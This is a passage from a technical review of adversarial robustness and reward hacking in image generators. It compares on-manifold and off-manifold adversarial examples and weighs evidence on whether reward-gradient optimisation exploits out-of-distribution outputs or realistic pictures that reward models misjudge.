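Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially ordinary generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a picture that could have appeared in the test set. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures and attacked each classifier. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often on classifiers with lower test error. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often whatever the test error.

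Consistent with this pattern, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that, for two-layer networks, a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the surrounding space makes off-manifold attacks easier without harming accuracy on new data.

However, good generalisation doesn't guarantee on-manifold robustness. Test error measures how often a network makes mistakes on random data, but an attack can succeed if there is even one mistake within reach. The network trained on spheres had no measurable test error, yet it had on-manifold errors close to typical points. More training data reduces on-manifold errors, but an optimiser may still find one when test accuracy is high.

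If on-manifold errors are test errors, training on them should improve test accuracy. Adversarial training, a standard defence, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. When Stutz and colleagues did this with on-manifold examples, test error on FONTS fell substantially, especially with few training pictures. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly vanished on Fashion-MNIST. With the VAE-GAN trained on all classes, test error rose slightly, as one would expect if some of the added pictures had the wrong labels.

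### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of classifiers' weakness comes from on-manifold errors. They approximated the manifold in two ways, one of which uses a generator that takes the class as an input. Their attack searches over the generator's latent code, much as Stutz and colleagues' attack does. They tested it on networks with standard training and on networks adversarially trained against ordinary attacks. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

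| Dataset | Training | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack through generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger against both standard and adversarially trained networks. The table clearly supports this only for adversarially trained networks, which are protected against ordinary attacks but not against attacks made through the generator. With standard training, both attacks nearly always succeed, and the ordinary one is stronger on MNIST.

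The changes being compared also differ in size. Xiao and colleagues chose the limit on the code based on the quality of the generated pictures, and acknowledge that the result can be far from the original. A large step in the code may therefore change the true class. Giving the generator the class as an input makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Their adversarial training with pictures from the generator raised accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7 to 78.1 percent, in line with the link to generalisation, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8 to 78.9 percent. The drop on CIFAR-10 also suggests that some of these pictures were not valid members of their class.

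Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out how much it matters to require that an attack preserve the true class when the classifier is linear. The true class depends on the score w*ᵀx, and the classifier has learned the score ŵᵀx. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true score, so the change to x must be perpendicular to w*. The shortest consistent attack has length |ŵᵀx| / ‖ŵ⊥‖, where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*, and the shortest attack of any kind has length |ŵᵀx| / ‖ŵ‖. If the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w* is 0.9, ‖ŵ⊥‖ is 0.44 times ‖ŵ‖, so a consistent attack must be about 2.3 times as long. Counting every changed answer as an error therefore overstates a classifier's weakness, and the overstatement grows as the classifier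 improves. Attacks that cause genuine errors still exist unless ŵ and w* are perfectly aligned. An exploit of a reward model has to meet much the same condition, since it raises the learned score without raising the true one.

Xiao and colleagues' other approximation allows a comparison at equal size. They computed the directions in which the training pictures of each class vary most and least, then limited an attack to one group or the other. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell to 12 percent under an attack along the 500 directions of greatest variation, to 22 percent along the 500 directions of least variation, and to 5 percent with all directions allowed. For an adversarially trained network, their description of the results contradicts their conclusion about which group lowered accuracy more, so that comparison is hard to use.

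This approximation, too, includes points off the manifold. It uses five hundred directions, many more than estimates of the dimension of natural images suggest, and most combinations of them would not look like photographs. The number of dimensions in the approximate surface may also help explain why Shamir and colleagues, who used a 128-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10, found that on-surface attacks had to be about six times as long as unconstrained ones.

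### Why adversarial training favours off-manifold directions

Xiao and colleagues also give a proof that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions. In their model, each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and λᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i. In off-manifold directions, λᵢ is zero or close to it. The classifier learns the mean and variances by maximising the likelihood of the data, so its loss contains the term uᵢ² / (2λᵢ) for a deviation of uᵢ in direction i. A step of fixed length raises the loss most where λᵢ is smallest, and the increase grows without bound as λᵢ approaches zero. An unrestricted attack therefore goes almost entirely off the manifold. An attack confined to the manifold still raises the loss, but by a finite amount.

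Adversarial training fits the variances to the attacked data. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, it multiplies each λᵢ by

½ + 1/(Lλᵢ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλᵢ)),

where L is a constant that is larger for weaker attacks. If Lλᵢ is 100, as in a direction of large variance, the factor is 1.02. If Lλᵢ is 0.01, it is about 110. Training thus changes the model greatly in directions where the data hardly vary and barely changes it along the manifold.

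Xiao and colleagues observed a similar pattern in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary attacks on adversarially trained networks increased the variance of the images in the directions where it had been smallest, but not where it had been largest. But the proof depends on a loss that measures how improbable an input is, and this loss is very large off the manifold by construction. An ordinary classifier's loss doesn't have this property. The model therefore plausibly explains the pattern in the table, but it doesn't establish a general law about neural networks.

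### Leaks through diffusion models, and cases with a known answer

Better generators don't necessarily prevent off-manifold changes. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) discusses attacks that add a classifier's gradient to the picture at every step of a diffusion model. The results look realistic, but they often differ only by faint noise from the pictures the model would have made without the gradient, as in an ordinary attack. Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards the manifold while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest error, so that it ends up at an error just beside the manifold. In these attacks the gradient acts directly on the unfinished picture, so it can easily introduce off-manifold changes.

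To find the kinds of errors that occur in ordinary photographs, Collins and colleagues average the gradient over rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the picture, which weakens the faint noise. They also steer the diffusion model towards pictures with features of both the true and the wrong class. The resulting pictures fooled other classifiers more often and were statistically closer to real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Errors on real photographs are on-manifold by definition. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them may misclassify a shark lying on sand.

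With computer graphics, researchers can be fairly sure that an adversarial example lies on the data manifold and that its label is correct. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects, drawing the camera and lighting settings from fixed ranges. They then searched those same ranges for settings that made a classifier fail. The search never changes the object, so the true class stays the same. For 71 percent of the pictures that a standard convolutional network classified correctly, the search found nearby settings that caused an error, moving the camera by only 1.8 percent of its range on average. For a vision transformer, a more recent design, it found such errors for 85 percent.

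These classifiers were not very accurate, which makes nearby errors less surprising. The convolutional network classified 75 percent of new pictures correctly and the transformer only 58 percent. Madan and colleagues got a similar result with much better classifiers on simpler data, which they drew at random from two separate boxes in a high-dimensional space. Networks that were more than 99 percent accurate still had an error near every correctly classified point, unless the training set was extremely large. Avoiding this took almost 100 times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not make the attack less successful.

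The true label is also certain in a test by Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They attacked detectors that distinguish real pictures from AI-generated ones, and everything a generator makes is AI-generated, whatever it looks like. They kept Stable Diffusion and the prompt fixed and used the detector's gradient to adjust the starting noise, as in noise optimisation with a reward model. The detectors had classified the initial pictures as generated. For each of 1,000 prompts, the search found several pictures that a detector classified as real, often within about ten steps.

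Retraining with 6,000 of these pictures added to the training data made the detectors significantly better at recognising pictures from generators they had not been trained on. This supports the link between on-manifold errors and generalisation for pictures far more complex than handwritten characters. The pictures lie on the generator's surface, but the search does nothing to keep the noise typical of a Gaussian, apart from stopping as soon as it succeeds. Some of them may therefore be pictures that the generator would almost never produce from random noise.

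## The case that reward-gradient exploits leave the data distribution

Training on reward gradients does not limit how far outputs can move, so a generator may move much further from realistic pictures than an adversarial example does. Many researchers think this is how reward hacking arises. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that most reward models for pictures and video are accurate only near the manifold of their training data, and that a generator under optimisation easily exploits the regions away from it. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly write that noise optimisation produces pictures that the generator normally would not, and that the reward model's scores for them are unreliable.

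The score is an extrapolation for pictures unlike those that people compared, and it is too high for some and too low for others. A generator that follows the gradient moves toward higher scores, so it tends to find the places where the score is too high, whereas random movement would lead to both kinds of error. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues gives a reason to expect the score to have steep slopes away from the data, since ordinary training leaves a network's random initial weights unchanged in directions orthogonal to the data.

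*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) proposes a more specific weakness, that reward models are hypersensitive to high-frequency features (fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next). It says that gradient methods exploit this with perturbations that ruin the picture, and illustrates the effect with pictures from the generator SDXL over 30 steps of noise optimisation on the reward model PickScore. The examples fit the account, but they don't measure how far the pictures are from the data.

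### Naive guidance when the data lie in a subspace

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, prove a version of the claim for guidance, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adds a reward term to the unfinished sample at every denoising step. Naive guidance adds the reward gradient itself, computed at the unfinished sample. Their proposition makes these assumptions:

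- Every data point has the form x = Au, where u has d components, x has D, and d is much smaller than D. The columns of A are orthonormal, so the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace.
- At noise time t, the unfinished sample is α(t)x plus Gaussian noise of variance h(t) = 1 − α(t)².
- The generator knows the exact denoising direction ∇log pₜ(x), the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data.
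- The reward is gᵀx, and g is orthogonal to the subspace.

The last assumption makes this an extreme case. Since gᵀx is zero for every data point, the evaluator gives all real examples the same score, and the only way to raise the score is to leave the subspace.

Let x⊥ be the part of the unfinished sample that is orthogonal to the subspace. The denoising direction has an orthogonal part of −x⊥/h(t), which pulls the sample back towards the subspace and grows stronger as the noise falls. Guidance of strength b adds bg, which pushes it out. If m is the average of x⊥, s the time since generation began and τ the noise time still to go, then

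dm/ds = (½ − 1/h(τ)) m + bg.

Solving this equation up to the end of generation gives m = Cg, where

C = ∫ exp(τ/2 − ∫₀^τ dv/h(v)) b dτ.

Guo and colleagues take h(t) = 1 − exp(−√t). Then 1/h(v) is at most 1 + 1/√v, so the exponent is at least −τ/2 − 2√τ, which is at least −5/2 during the last unit of time. If the guidance strength stays above b₀ during that period, C is greater than e^(−5/2) b₀, or about 0.08b₀. The finished sample therefore lies off the subspace on average, at a distance proportional to the guidance strength. Because the equation is linear, the same calculation covers a linear reward whose gradient also has a tangent component, with g replaced by the normal component g⊥.

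The bound depends on the choice of h. The equation for m assumes that noise is added at a constant rate of 1, for which h(t) would be 1 − e^(−t), which is smaller near t = 0 than the h used in the bound. With this smaller h, the pull back to the subspace becomes so strong as t approaches 0 that an exact sampler would remove the orthogonal component completely. A sampler that stopped at a small t = ε would leave about bε ln(4/ε) times g, which is 0.06bg for ε = 0.01. Real samplers take finite steps and use a learned denoising direction, so how much of the orthogonal component survives has to be measured experimentally.

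Guo and colleagues ran such an experiment with d = 16 and D = 64. They drew u from a Gaussian, trained a network with 14.8 million parameters to denoise the data, and guided it towards high values of 10 − (θᵀx − 3)². Naive guidance always pushed along the reward gradient g, with a strength proportional to the gap between the expected and the target reward. They divided the length of each sample's orthogonal part by the length of its part inside the subspace. This ratio was much larger with naive guidance than with the alternative they propose.

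### A guidance term that stays in the subspace

The alternative differentiates the reward of the finished sample that the generator expects to produce. Let x̂₀(xₜ) be the average of all clean data points that could have led to the unfinished sample xₜ. A standard result, Tweedie's formula, gives

x̂₀(xₜ) = (xₜ + h(t) ∇log pₜ(xₜ)) / α(t).

The orthogonal part of xₜ is x⊥, and the orthogonal part of h(t) ∇log pₜ(xₜ) is −x⊥, so the two cancel. The estimate x̂₀ therefore always lies in the subspace, and it does not change when xₜ moves orthogonally to the subspace. The guidance term is

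−β(t) ∇(y − gᵀx̂₀(xₜ))²,

where y is a target reward, β(t) sets the strength, and the gradient is taken with respect to xₜ. Since orthogonal moves leave x̂₀ unchanged, the gradient has no orthogonal component. This holds for every g and every distribution of the data within the subspace. In the extreme case of the proposition, where g is entirely orthogonal, the guidance is simply zero. With a learned denoising network the cancellation is only approximate.

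Staying in the subspace is not the same as staying in the data distribution. For concave rewards and a denoising direction that is linear in x, Guo and colleagues prove that repeated guidance of this kind brings the average sample close to the point of the subspace that maximises

f(x) − (λ/2)(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

where f is the reward, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the pretraining data. The second term penalises distance from the mean, most heavily in directions in which the data vary little. The pretrained generator thus limits how far guidance can go. When Guo and colleagues also retrained the generator on its own guided samples, this limit disappeared, and in the simulation the samples moved out of the region that the pretraining data covered. In theory they never leave the subspace, but they do become improbable.

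Guo and colleagues found similar evidence in a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They built a reward by giving an image classifier a new final layer with random weights, then optimised that reward with their structure-preserving guidance. As the reward rose, photorealistic pictures with detailed backgrounds became abstract and stylised. These pictures aren't exploits, because a random reward isn't meant to predict anything, but they show that realism can fade even under a method designed to preserve the structure of the data.

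### Drift in noise optimisation

Zhai and colleagues measured drift with a learned reward. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures of 45 animals and ran 50 steps of noise optimisation for each prompt. Their baseline was the direct noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues, including its constraint that keeps the noise typical of a Gaussian. Zhai and colleagues argue that such a constraint is not enough, because a small change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their own method, MIRA, penalises change in the pictures. It minimises

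−r(x₀) + β KL(p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀)),

where z₀ is the starting noise, z the optimised noise, and the second term a KL penalty. The KL divergence is too expensive to compute, so MIRA replaces it with

Σₜ σₜ² (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²),

where s is the network's denoising direction and σₜ² the noise variance at step t.

By this measure, the baseline's pictures drifted further with every stage of the optimisation, while MIRA's drift stayed near zero. MIRA's result is close to guaranteed, because the method penalises the quantity being measured. CMMD is a more independent measure. It compares two sets of pictures by their features in CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. Compared with 900 pictures from the unmodified generator, the baseline's pictures had a CMMD of 0.281 and MIRA's had 0.063.

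People also preferred MIRA's pictures. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of pictures optimised for an aesthetic score, one from each method. MIRA won 80.3 percent of the comparisons, with undecided answers counted as half a win. The advantage was much smaller on SDXL with the reward model HPSv2, where MIRA won 55.75 percent.

The table gives results for the aesthetic score on the animal prompts. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, preferred a method's picture to the unmodified generator's.

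| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to unmodified generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 ordinary pictures | 6.11 | 24.1 | 55.6 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42.2 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60.0 |

Direct noise optimisation fits the off-distribution account well. It raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points, but its pictures moved away from the generator's usual output and did worse than unoptimised pictures in GPT-4o's evaluation.

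The comparison with MIRA is weaker evidence, because MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, about a thirteenth of the baseline's gain. Picking the highest-scoring of 50 ordinary pictures raised it by 0.74. MIRA's pictures may therefore look better because MIRA optimised less, whether or not drift harmed the baseline's. In a related test, Zhai and colleagues found that a heavier penalty lowers the reward and improves the match with the prompt, and they note that stopping early does the same. A fairer test would stop the baseline when its score reached 5.65 and compare the pictures then.

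### Steering towards near and distant classes

A 2026 study, *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, varied how far the reward asked the generator to move. It used a sampler that Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, had trained on ImageNet. This generator takes a class label, such as "panda", and can't read a text prompt. The reward model does read the prompt, so any match between picture and prompt has to come from the reward. From an unfinished picture x at time t, the sampler can draw finished pictures X₁ that x might become. Steering then follows the gradient of

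Vₜ(x) = log E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x],

which measures the reward to be expected from x.

The study gave the generator one class and the reward model a prompt for another, using 50 pairs of classes at various distances, measured by how far apart CLIP places the two names. For near pairs, steering changed the animal. When the generator's class was "panda" and the prompt asked for a lion, a classifier not used for steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81.

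Beyond a certain distance, the reward stayed high but the other checks failed. HPSv2, the reward used for steering, averaged 0.34, close to its value when class and prompt matched. Two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward, another model of human preferences, averaged −0.71, compared with 0.30 for matched pairs. The pictures also lay far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Steering with PickScore instead of HPSv2 gave the same pattern.

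The far pairs got about the same reward as the matched pairs but failed every other check, so a difference in how much reward the sampler gained can't explain the failure. This makes the result better evidence than a comparison of two optimisation methods. When the study added a term for classifier validity to the reward, the pictures kept their class better but gained less reward, which the study calls a trade-off rather than a fix.

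The study also warns that all four of its checks come from the same ecosystem of CLIP-style pretraining, and treats them as proxies for the truth. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. But HPSv2 also builds on CLIP, and shared blind spots would make the checks more likely to accept the pictures it rates highly. Shared pretraining is therefore more likely to hide an exploit than to make all four checks reject pictures that HPSv2 accepts.

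Distance from two ImageNet classes does not establish that a picture lies outside HPSv2's training distribution. A realistic picture of some third animal would also be far from both classes, and HPSv2 was trained on people's choices among pictures for a wide range of prompts. The pictures fail as examples of either class, but that does not establish whether HPSv2's annotators would have found them strange.

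### Whether drift causes the hacking

Hacking and drift appear together in all of these experiments. That does not establish the off-distribution view's claim that the evaluator errs because the output has left the distribution, since long optimisation could produce both without one causing the other.

Some of Zhai and colleagues' own results show hacking without extrapolation. They also optimised the darkness of a picture, which is a simple formula on its pixels. With a prompt that asked for a white cat, direct noise optimisation produced an almost completely black picture with no cat. The picture is surely unusual, but the formula has no training distribution to leave, and it measured darkness correctly. It didn't account for the cat that the user wanted. *GARDO* (2025) describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where a generator rewarded for legible text made noisy pictures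 with blurred backgrounds. If the text was legible, the reward measured legibility accurately but didn't account for the quality of the rest of the picture.

An aesthetic score also doesn't take the prompt into account. Zhai and colleagues' main example of reward hacking is a picture that has a high aesthetic score but doesn't show the fly in its prompt. A beautiful picture of something else would deserve a high aesthetic score, so this example alone doesn't show that the evaluator made a mistake. Showing that would require asking people to rate the picture's beauty without seeing the prompt.

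Drift can also be harmless. The steered panda left the generator's distribution for "panda" and became a recognisable lion, which matched the prompt. Training is meant to move the generator some way from the reference, and *GARDO* points out that penalising every departure slows learning, because the reference usually does not score very well on the reward.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* looks for the cause in the training target. It estimates from 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts that the highest achievable reward varies by prompt, whereas earlier methods subtract the same constant from the reward for all prompts. If training pushes every prompt towards the same reward level, that level may be higher than any good picture could score for some prompts. The generator could then increase the reward further only by exploiting an error in the evaluator, and that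 error could lie on or off the data manifold.

The sampler is another possible cause. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study guidance in a setting where the reward contains no errors at all. The data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and the reward is −‖x − a‖² for a known target point a. Guidance is supposed to sample from the tilted distribution, which multiplies the original density by exp(λr(x)), where λ sets the strength. An exact sampler has to average exp(λr) over all the finished outputs that an unfinished one could become. Practical samplers estimate this average from a few draws, often just one. For a single draw, Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the resulting distribution exactly. With q = λv, the results are:

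| | Exact guidance | Guidance from one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance from the old mean to a that the mean moves | 2q/(1 + 2q) | √(πq) e^(−q) erfi(√q) |
| Remaining share of the variance | 1/(1 + 2q) | e^(−2q) |

Here erfi is the imaginary error function. For q = 1, exact guidance moves the mean 67 percent of the way to a and leaves a third of the variance. Guidance from one draw moves the mean 108 percent of the way and leaves 14 percent of the variance, so the outputs overshoot the target and lose variety even though the reward is exactly right. More draws help very slowly, because the distance between the results for k draws and for one draw grows at most in proportion to √(log k).

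Dandapanthula and Boffi correct the error by weakening the guidance while much of the noise remains. In a test with FLUX.1-dev and ImageReward, the prompt described an archaeologist brushing old talismans. Ordinary guidance produced an unnatural picture without a brush, and the corrected version produced a more natural one with a brush. Both used the same reward model, so some of what looks like a flaw in the reward model may come from the sampler. But weaker guidance also means less optimisation, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between MIRA and its baseline.

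Their second result is relevant to the far pairs in the steering study. When the data form separate clusters, a sampler that draws finished outputs from an unfinished one usually gets outputs from the cluster it is already in. The estimate then contains almost no information about a distant cluster, however high its reward. In one example, the data form two equally large clusters and the reward penalises the left-hand one by a constant amount. If the penalty were large, exact guidance would choose the right-hand cluster almost every time, but guidance from any finite number of draws does so only half the time, because the reward is flat within each cluster and so has no gradient there. A sampler steered from "panda" towards a very different class could fail for a similar reason and end up between the two.

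That would explain why the far pictures don't show the prompted class, but not why HPSv2 scored them about as high as pictures that matched their prompts. If the classifiers' labels are correct and the prompted class is missing, HPSv2 overrated those pictures, whatever the sampler's role in producing them.

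## The case that reward-gradient exploits are plausible outputs the evaluator misjudges

A reward model can also overrate ordinary, realistic pictures, and a generator can then raise its score by moving towards them without leaving the data distribution. Clark and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they describe reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward.

Some of the errors come from the labels, because people often disagree about which of two pictures is better. Shen and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 65.7 percent for the ImageReward test set and 59.7 percent for HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. If every annotator chose the generally preferred picture with the same probability p, two annotators would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². p would then be about 0.78 for the first dataset and 0.72 for the second, so roughly a quarter of individual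 choices would go against the general preference.

Random errors of this kind would not be enough to produce exploits. Suppose that, among ordinary pictures, the learned score is the true score plus an independent error, and that the true score and the error are Gaussian with variances σₜ² and σₑ². A picture whose learned score is Δ above average then has an expected true score that is Δ · σₜ²/(σₜ² + σₑ²) above average. The expected true score rises less than the learned score, but it still rises. An exploit requires a systematic error, such as a learned score that increases with a feature people don't value and the generator can add to every picture.

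Even without reward gradients, a search can find plausible outputs that the evaluator misjudges. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) discusses methods in which an unmodified generator proposes candidates and a scoring model picks among them. It warns that the search overfits to the scorer's biases, so an aesthetic scorer may pick an attractive picture that leaves out details of the prompt.

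### Tuning a generator until a classifier sees cats

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion by passing the reward gradient back through the sampling steps. To save memory, it stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest when needed. DRaFT also leaves the original weight matrices W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them, so that a corrected layer computes

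h = W₀x + BAx,

where A and B are narrow matrices. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Passing the gradient back through only the last few steps made training faster.

In one test, the evaluator was ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The prompt named a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was the log probability the classifier gave to "cat". The tuned generator produced animals that had cat-like textures but mostly kept the shape of the animal in the prompt. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, as earlier research on ImageNet classifiers had found.

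These changes are visible and meaningful, like those in the latent-space attacks on classifiers. But the evidence is a few example pictures, with no success rate or human labels. Some people might see a mouse with a cat's fur as partly a cat, which would make the classifier's output less clearly wrong.

Collins and colleagues used NatADiff, their method of steering a diffusion model towards a classifier's errors, to generate pictures meant to fool a ResNet-50. They showed 60 pictures to 22 participants and found that the pictures reliably appeared to show the true class. This supports the claim that the classifier was wrong, but it doesn't establish that the pictures were realistic, since people can recognise an animal in a picture that could never be a photograph.

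### Colour, detail and smoothness

Training on reward models often changes the style of the pictures. When Clark and colleagues tuned the generator on HPSv2, using prompts naming 45 common animals, its pictures became more colourful and less photorealistic. Combining the corrections learned from HPSv2 and PickScore made the pictures more saturated and detailed than the original generator's. In a larger run on several rewards, the generator sometimes added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Long training on the aesthetic score produced the near-identical pictures described earlier.

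A detailed drawing is a plausible picture, but the evaluator wrongly scores it above a simple one when someone has asked for a simple one. The same training also brought real improvements. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the tuned generator almost always produced what the prompt described, while the original did so less than half the time.

The style biases differ between reward models and between generators. Shen and colleagues cite research in which reward models gave higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail, roughly the opposite of the effect in DRaFT. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies generators that fill in missing parts of a picture, found biases in brightness, composition and colour in both HPSv2 and PickScore. One generator trained with HPSv2 produced excessively bright light, overly intricate details and unnaturally vivid colours, but the same biases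 affected other generators differently.

The word "unnaturally" matters because a bias learned from ordinary pictures can lead a generator to produce pictures unlike them. If an evaluator has learned from ordinary comparisons that more colour is better, its score may keep rising past the most colourful picture any annotator saw, and the resulting exploit would be off-manifold.

Human ratings can help distinguish the two stages. In the FLUX.1-dev experiment described earlier, Shen and colleagues had five people rate the pictures for each of 500 prompts. They tested ReFL and their own reimplementation of DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT that uses only the last sampling step, with HPSv2.1 as the reward for both.

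| | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism (%) | Excellent aesthetics (%) | Excellent overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Tuned with DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Tuned with ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

With DRaFT-LV, the score rose while realism stayed the same and overall quality did not improve, as one would expect if the generator had moved to equally plausible pictures that the evaluator overrates. The fall in the overall rating from 5.3 to 4.7 percent is about the size of the sampling error for 2,500 ratings, so it is not evidence that the pictures got worse. With ReFL, the score rose only slightly more, but realism fell by a third, which fits the off-distribution view better. Both runs used the same reward model, generator and raters, so neither view describes every run.

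### Defects that evaluators overlook

An evaluator may also fail to detect a defect that is obvious to people. Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures test this directly. The table gives results for more evaluators, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Evaluator | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Defective picture scored higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
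| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward (general quality) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

With 202 pairs, the result for HPS is indistinguishable from guessing. The object detector usually gave both pictures the same score, presumably because it still identifies a warped racket as a racket. HPSv2's training pictures came from many different generators, so they probably included defects like these.

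Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by asking an existing vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure reworded the question until the model's answers fitted a small set of labelled examples. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the 80 percent may be too high for new pictures.

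Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made the images more realistic. Hong and colleagues tuned two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o rate realism on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger model's score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after tuning on HPS alone, but rose to 0.66 after tuning on HPS with ArtifactReward. The smaller model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 with HPS alone and to 0.58 with both.

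This training used policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, rather than reward gradients. The pair test is evidence about evaluators, and neither it nor the training results show which outputs reward gradients would produce. A generator that follows the gradient of HPS might reach these overlooked defects, or it might first reach a different error toward which the score rises more steeply.

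### Realistic pictures with the wrong content

Other biases concern what a picture shows. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect was smaller but still present when they were told to rank by fidelity and quality instead of their own aesthetic preference.

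Reward models have the same tendency. On two collections of real photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels. HPSv3 is a good test case because its training data included real photographs, whereas most other preference models were trained only on AI-generated pictures. Its bias on real faces is therefore hard to attribute to unfamiliar input.

Mannering and colleagues then followed the gradient of the reward model HPSv2.1 using ReNO, a noise-optimisation method for one-step generators, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 optimisation steps on PixArt-α, the average rating had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 and the reward from 0.284 to 0.348. Fine-tuning with DRaFT and with a similar method also made generated faces more attractive.

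Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the true score measures. If it measures what people choose, a reward model that favours attractive faces predicts their choices correctly. If it measures image quality, the annotators made the mistake and the reward model learned it from them. For the prompt that asked for an unattractive face, the output contradicts the request, and it matched the prompt less well as the reward model's score rose.

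Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They used prompts that don't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", and searched for starting noise from which the generator would draw a person of a particular race and gender. They then applied ReNO. Among pictures that initially showed a non-White person, 89 percent showed a White person after optimisation on HPS, 76 percent after ImageReward and 36 percent after CLIP. A White doctor matches the prompt no better than a Black doctor does, so any score increase from this change is an error.

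Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". Nobody had optimised these pictures against the reward models. The models' errors on them are in the same direction as the changes under optimisation, as the on-manifold view predicts.

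The unusual starting noise may explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for this noise, so almost any change might return the generator to the people it usually draws. However, the pictures kept their original race more often when the researchers minimised the reward instead, and optimising CLIP changed the race shown in far fewer pictures than optimising HPS. The study identified race by comparing CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had reported their own race, and it did not measure how realistic the optimised pictures looked.

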